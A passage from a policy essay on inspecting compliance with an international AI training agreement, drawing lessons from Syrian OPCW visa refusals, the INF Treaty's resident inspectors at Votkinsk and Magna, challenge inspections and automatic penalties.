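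A limit on rejections would have to apply to each speciality separately. Suppose a pool of 200 includes 12 people who can read the code for a training run. A host allowed to reject 5% of the pool could remove 10 of those 12. Even a limit of one specialist would not have helped the OPCW much, because Syria would have rejected the lead technical expert. A very strict limit could also force an honest host to admit someone it has good reason to think is a spy.

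Substitutes from agreed third countries would suit a case like Syria's better. Both sides would choose reserve inspectors in advance, and if the host rejected an inspector, a reserve with a valid visa would travel instead. Syria told the Security Council that the expert it rejected was easy to replace, and sending a reserve to ask the same questions would have tested that claim within days. Substitutes could also have kept inspections going in Iraq in November 1997. Richard Butler objected to letting Iraq choose his inspectors' nationality, but his objection would have had less force if both sides had agreed on the reserves before the dispute.

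A host can still use substitution to remove its most effective questioner, and replacements with AI expertise may be hard to find. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that struggles to hire one good specialist will find it even harder to keep a second in reserve, especially one from outside the United States and China.

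### Living beside the factory

Resident inspectors, who live near a site for months or years, do not need a new visa for each check. The INF Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union each to monitor one of the other's missile plants continuously for 13 years. The first teams, 24 Americans and 22 Soviets, arrived on 2 July 1988, according to the official history by the US On-Site Inspection Agency.

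The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. Its factory had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-25's second stage was 20 centimetres longer, one of the few differences that inspectors could measure.

The Soviets had to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to be an SS-20 before it reached the gate. The Americans measured the railcar and could take an X-ray image of the missile inside its canister. Eight times a year they could also choose a missile, have its canister opened and look inside. They watched every road vehicle and railcar that left, and patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter, but they had no right to enter the factory.

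The United States was not making a comparable missile, so it opened a Hercules Corporation plant in Magna, Utah, to Soviet inspectors. The plant had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile and was still making others, and 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. The inspectors used a tape and a measuring rod to check whether any cargo was as big as the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long. The agency's director praised Hercules, a private company, for its cooperation "after a difficult start".

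Each host built permanent housing for the other side's inspectors, at the other side's expense. The Soviet inspectors lived in a $1.6 million complex in a suburb of Salt Lake City, with a swimming pool and a tennis court. The Americans lived on about two and a half acres beside the Votkinsk factory. Up to 23 of the 30 Americans worked for a contractor, Hughes, which supplied technicians, linguists, medical staff and cooks. According to Phyllis Sanders, the team's nurse, the Americans had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave the compound, and the Russians often refused.

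### The X-ray dispute of March 1990

The most serious disagreement at Votkinsk concerned the X-ray scanner, CargoScan. American engineers declared it ready in early 1990, but Soviet officials raised questions about radiation safety, tape storage and joint operation. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. The two sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building inside the American compound, under constant American observation, while their governments discussed what to do.

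On the evening of 9 March the Soviets announced that they were moving the missile out. The American commander declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights, ordered photographs and asked to see inside the canister, which the Soviets opened. Two more missiles left that day after inspectors had measured the railcars but not scanned them. The American secretary of state protested to his Soviet counterpart, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks they agreed on changes to the procedure, and the scanner was working by the end of March.

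A visiting team refused in the same way would have had to leave without an answer. The resident American team knew exactly how many missiles had left unscanned and had checked each one in some other way. It also still had a chance to scan the next missile, so the Soviets could not end the matter by waiting for the team to go home.

### Why the monitoring lasted

The INF monitoring ran for its full 13 years, through the collapse of the Soviet Union, and ended at midnight on 31 May 2001 (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S.-Russia Sign Agreement To End Medium-Range Missile Inspections*, 2000). American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under another treaty, START, until 4 December 2009, the day before it expired, for a total of more than 21 years.

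Reciprocity helped at first, because officials at each site constantly compared their treatment of inspectors with the treatment at the other. A Soviet official who made life difficult for American inspectors at Votkinsk could expect trouble for Soviet inspectors at Magna. The arrangement also exposed few of the hosts' secrets, since inspectors stayed outside the factory walls. By May 1991 both sides had destroyed their declared INF missiles, so neither had much to gain by secretly building a few more.

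But reciprocity can't explain the last years. By 2009 Russia had no monitors in the United States, according to The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On*. It still hosted the Americans until the treaty was about to expire. The fixed term probably mattered more by then, because Russia could end the mission early only by breaking or leaving a treaty it otherwise wanted. In Syria, by contrast, the host could reconsider every time the mission came up for another three-month extension.

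The lack of reciprocity made renewal difficult once the term ended. The United States wanted the monitoring to continue and Russia refused (AFP's *US inspectors quit Russia missile plant as treaty ends*, 2009), although a proposal the Bush administration sent to Russia in late 2008 had already left the mission out (Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Votkinsk*, 2009). New START then had no monitoring at factory gates and only required each side to report within 48 hours when a missile left a factory (NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*). If the Votkinsk mission had survived, Americans living there might have kept counting new missiles after March 2020, when the pandemic stopped ordinary inspections.

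### Residents at a data centre

Resident inspectors at a data centre would avoid visa delays and learn how the site normally runs. Mohamed ElBaradei argued in UNIDIR's *On-site Inspections and Verification* (1999) that a trained inspector on the spot comes to know what is "normal" and can therefore notice unusual events sooner.

But watching the gate would achieve much less than it did at Votkinsk. A missile had to leave the factory in a large railcar, while a trained AI model fits on a portable drive or can leave through a cable. Inspectors at the gate could count chips coming in and out, but to check the training itself, they would need to be near the power supply and the network equipment, where a host would find them harder to tolerate.

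The number of inspectors would also grow quickly. Teams of 30 at 20 data centres would total 600 people, about six times the OPCW's inspectorate by Andersson Sundén and colleagues' count. Most would not have to be AI specialists, just as most of the Americans at Votkinsk were not missile experts. An agreement could also station resident inspectors only at the largest sites and rely on visits for the rest.

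A host can stop resident inspectors from working by confining them to their compound, refusing visas to their replacements, or expelling them, which North Korea has done twice. But the inspectors' presence in the country makes the refusal obvious.

### Equipment before limits

The INF Treaty banned making missiles from the day the treaty entered into force, but the X-ray scanner that was supposed to check the ban at Votkinsk started working about 21 months later. The Soviet Union could keep shipping missiles while the two sides argued about the scanner. If the treaty had barred shipments until the scanner worked, any delay would have held up Soviet deliveries and given the Soviets good reason to settle the dispute sooner.

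An AI agreement could similarly require inspectors to install and test power meters and network taps before a data centre was allowed to start any large training run. If the agreement's limits on training took effect only once the equipment was ready, a host could postpone them by taking months to approve the wiring. A safer agreement would set a fixed date after which no site could train large models without working equipment.

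A host can still remove equipment that was installed early, as Iran did with the IAEA's cameras, but inspectors will have a record of normal operation and the date the record stopped. The agreement could treat missing data as grounds for a visit, whatever explanation the host gave.

### Neutral territory and conditional benefits

Two rival governments could agree to train their largest models only at data centres in a neutral country. The neutral government would issue visas to inspectors from both sides, so neither rival could block them on its own. This solves only the problem of entry, because each side must still agree to send its people, or in this case its code and data. Syria, for example, refused to meet an OPCW expert it had rejected, even in Beirut.

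Governments would probably not send their military models abroad, and companies would worry about theft. The neutral country would also become a host with its own reasons to refuse, since a larger neighbour might threaten its trade or electricity supply, or the country might want to keep the chips. Above all, inspectors would still need to check that neither rival was secretly training a large model at home. The neutral site would therefore reduce the need for domestic inspections only if both governments had few other advanced chips.

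An agreement could also tie a benefit to continued access. A supplier might deliver chips every three months, with the inspectorate confirming before each delivery that its visits were going ahead. The threat of delisting worked in much the same way for American inspections of Chinese auditors. Syria, by contrast, received no regular benefit from the OPCW that would stop when it refused a visa. Even suspending its vote required a separate decision by the treaty's members.

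A host could collect enough chips to break the agreement and only then refuse access. Smaller deliveries would limit this risk by making a banned training run take longer. The supplier could also undermine the agreement by stopping deliveries. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 within weeks of losing its fuel deliveries. A supplier would therefore have to promise to continue deliveries for as long as the host allowed access, even during unrelated disputes between the two governments, and politicians would find that promise hard to keep.

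### Why nobody has used the challenge inspection

The CWC makes a challenge inspection hard for the target state's allies to block. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote (31 of its 41 members) within 12 hours. Even so, no challenge inspection is known to have taken place.

Accusing another government carries political risks. Tucker reports complaints that some members described a challenge as an abuse of political power. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the suspected site, and the accused government may demand an inspection in return. A challenge could also come from a third government. Cuba, for instance, had accused the United States of breaking the treaty at the American base at Guantánamo Bay, so an American challenge to another country could have encouraged Cuba to issue its own.

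The accuser also risks finding nothing. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to discover a "smoking gun" such as filled munitions, though they might find a pattern of discrepancies. An inconclusive inspection would embarrass the government that requested it and make the suspect look innocent. A government with strong intelligence may prefer to publish an accusation, as the United States did with Iran, or to raise the question privately.

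These reasons reinforce one another over time. Challenge inspections would have become routine if members had used them every year, but after decades without any, the first would be a diplomatic crisis, so each government has a reason to let another go first. In 2002, officials and analysts already worried that the procedure would stop deterring cheating if members never used it. It may still have deterred some, but outsiders cannot measure that.

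### Inspections triggered by readings

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that inspections should not have to wait for one government to accuse another, because governments tend not to use challenge inspections against a violator with a powerful ally. They propose a global monitoring network that would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with voluntary reports from operators. An abnormal reading would automatically trigger an inspection.

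The idea deals well with the political problem because nobody has to reveal a spy or risk retaliation, and a host can admit inspectors without seeming to accept an accusation. It goes further than the nuclear test-ban treaty, one of its models. That treaty has a worldwide network of sensors, but an on-site inspection still needs a request from a member and 30 votes on a council of 51.

False alarms are a bigger difficulty. Suppose the network checks 1,000 data centres every month and two are violating the agreement. If it flags 80% of violators and 1% of compliant sites, it would flag an average of about 1.6 violators and ten compliant sites a month, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. Inspecting after every alarm would mean about 140 inspections a year. That would be manageable, since the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.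 But hosts might tire of opening data centres for alarms that were usually false.

A violator would also try to keep its readings normal. A large training run might cause no anomaly at a site already busy answering customers' questions. The operator could also raise the site's power use gradually beforehand to change what counted as normal. If the host supplied the data, it could falsify them or stop sending them, which is another reason to count missing data as an anomaly.

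Some disputes between governments would probably shift to the choice of trigger. A country with many large data centres would want a higher threshold than its rival would. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration for later work. Adding some random inspections would help, because a visit would then be only weak evidence that the inspectorate suspected something. The Americans could similarly open eight canisters a year at Votkinsk without first alleging anything.

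Even if an agreement triggers inspections automatically, the host can still refuse the inspectors' visas. An automatic trigger would therefore work best with inspectors who already live in the country or already have visas.

### What a refusal reveals

Many of these terms also make a refusal stronger evidence of a violation, because they give compliant hosts fewer reasons to refuse. Suppose that 20 of 100 hosts are violating an agreement, and that 90% of the violators and 30% of the compliant hosts refuse an inspection. Then 18 violators and 24 compliant hosts refuse, so the chance that a host is a violator is 43% if it refuses, up from 20% before the inspection was requested.

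If better terms cut refusals by compliant hosts to 5%, a refusal raises the chance that the host is violating the agreement to 82%, even though violators refuse as often as before. All these inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rates.

The table adds a case in which the terms also make refusal costly enough that only 60% of violators refuse.

| Terms of the agreement | Violators that refuse | Compliant hosts that refuse | Chance that a host that refuses is a violator |
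|---|---|---|---|
| Honest hosts have many reasons to refuse | 18 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 43% |
| Honest hosts have few reasons to refuse | 18 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 82% |
| Honest hosts have few reasons, and refusal is costly | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 75% |

In the last row, a refusal is slightly weaker evidence than in the row above, but eight violators admit inspectors instead of two. That is probably the better result if the inspectors can find evidence of a violation.

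The important number is the ratio of violators' refusal rate to compliant hosts' refusal rate. If violators refuse 90% of the time and compliant hosts 30%, the ratio is three to one. If compliant hosts refuse only 5% of the time, it rises to 18 to one. Negotiators can do little about a violator's wish to hide, so they have to reduce compliant hosts' reasons to refuse. Substitutes from third countries help a host that distrusts a particular nationality, agreed air routes help one whose inspectors or visitors cannot travel, and managed access helps one with trade secrets to protect.

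A clever violator will then use whichever excuse is left. If most honest refusals come from hosts under attack, a violator will claim to be in danger, and the low average rate of honest refusals will be misleading. Other governments would have to estimate how often an honest host in that situation would refuse. For a country whose nuclear sites had just been bombed, as Iran's had in 2025, that rate would be far above 5%.

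### Automatic penalties and honest hosts

The agreement could impose penalties for a refusal automatically, without a vote, which would avoid vetoes and long debates. For example, it might suspend chip deliveries after 48 hours without access and release the other side from its own limits after two weeks. A host would know the penalties in advance, and its allies could not persuade the other parties to waive them.

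In the figures above, a rule that punishes every refusal will punish 24 innocent governments along with 18 guilty ones if 30% of compliant hosts refuse. If only 5% refuse, it will punish four innocent governments. Severe automatic penalties therefore make sense only after negotiators have dealt with most of the honest reasons for refusal.

Even a justified penalty can lead a host to stop cooperating. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use a veto to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned as its drafters intended, but Iran then declared the Cairo agreement void.

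Public punishment can also make a dispute harder to settle. Mayhew and colleagues draw this lesson from the INF Treaty, which collapsed in 2019 after each side had accused the other of violations. They found that positions tend to harden once a dispute becomes public, and they recommend raising concerns early and, where possible, in confidence. With AI, however, an entire training run could take place during a month of confidential talks.

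During the first eight days of the dispute at Votkinsk, the Soviets did not have to let the Americans scan the railcar at once, but it stayed where the Americans could see it while the governments talked. An AI agreement could similarly require a host that refused access to switch off the disputed chips until the two sides settled the matter, with meters or satellites confirming that the chips were off. The host would keep its secrets during the talks but could not use the time to finish a training run.

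Such a pause would cost an honest host money, though perhaps not too much. Switching off 100,000 chips for five days would lose 12 million chip-hours, or $24 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. The agreement could compensate the host if inspectors later found nothing wrong. It could also reserve harsher penalties, such as an end to chip deliveries, for a host that also refused to switch off the chips. That second refusal would be more incriminating, because a host that only wanted to protect its secrets could have done so by accepting the pause.

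A host could still leave the agreement. The INF Treaty allowed either side to withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. An AI agreement would need a similar exit, since few governments would sign without one. But in six months, 100,000 chips could complete six training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a row, so the limits and inspections would have to continue until the notice period ended. If the host expelled the inspectors during that time, the other side would need the right to immediately stop observing its own limits.
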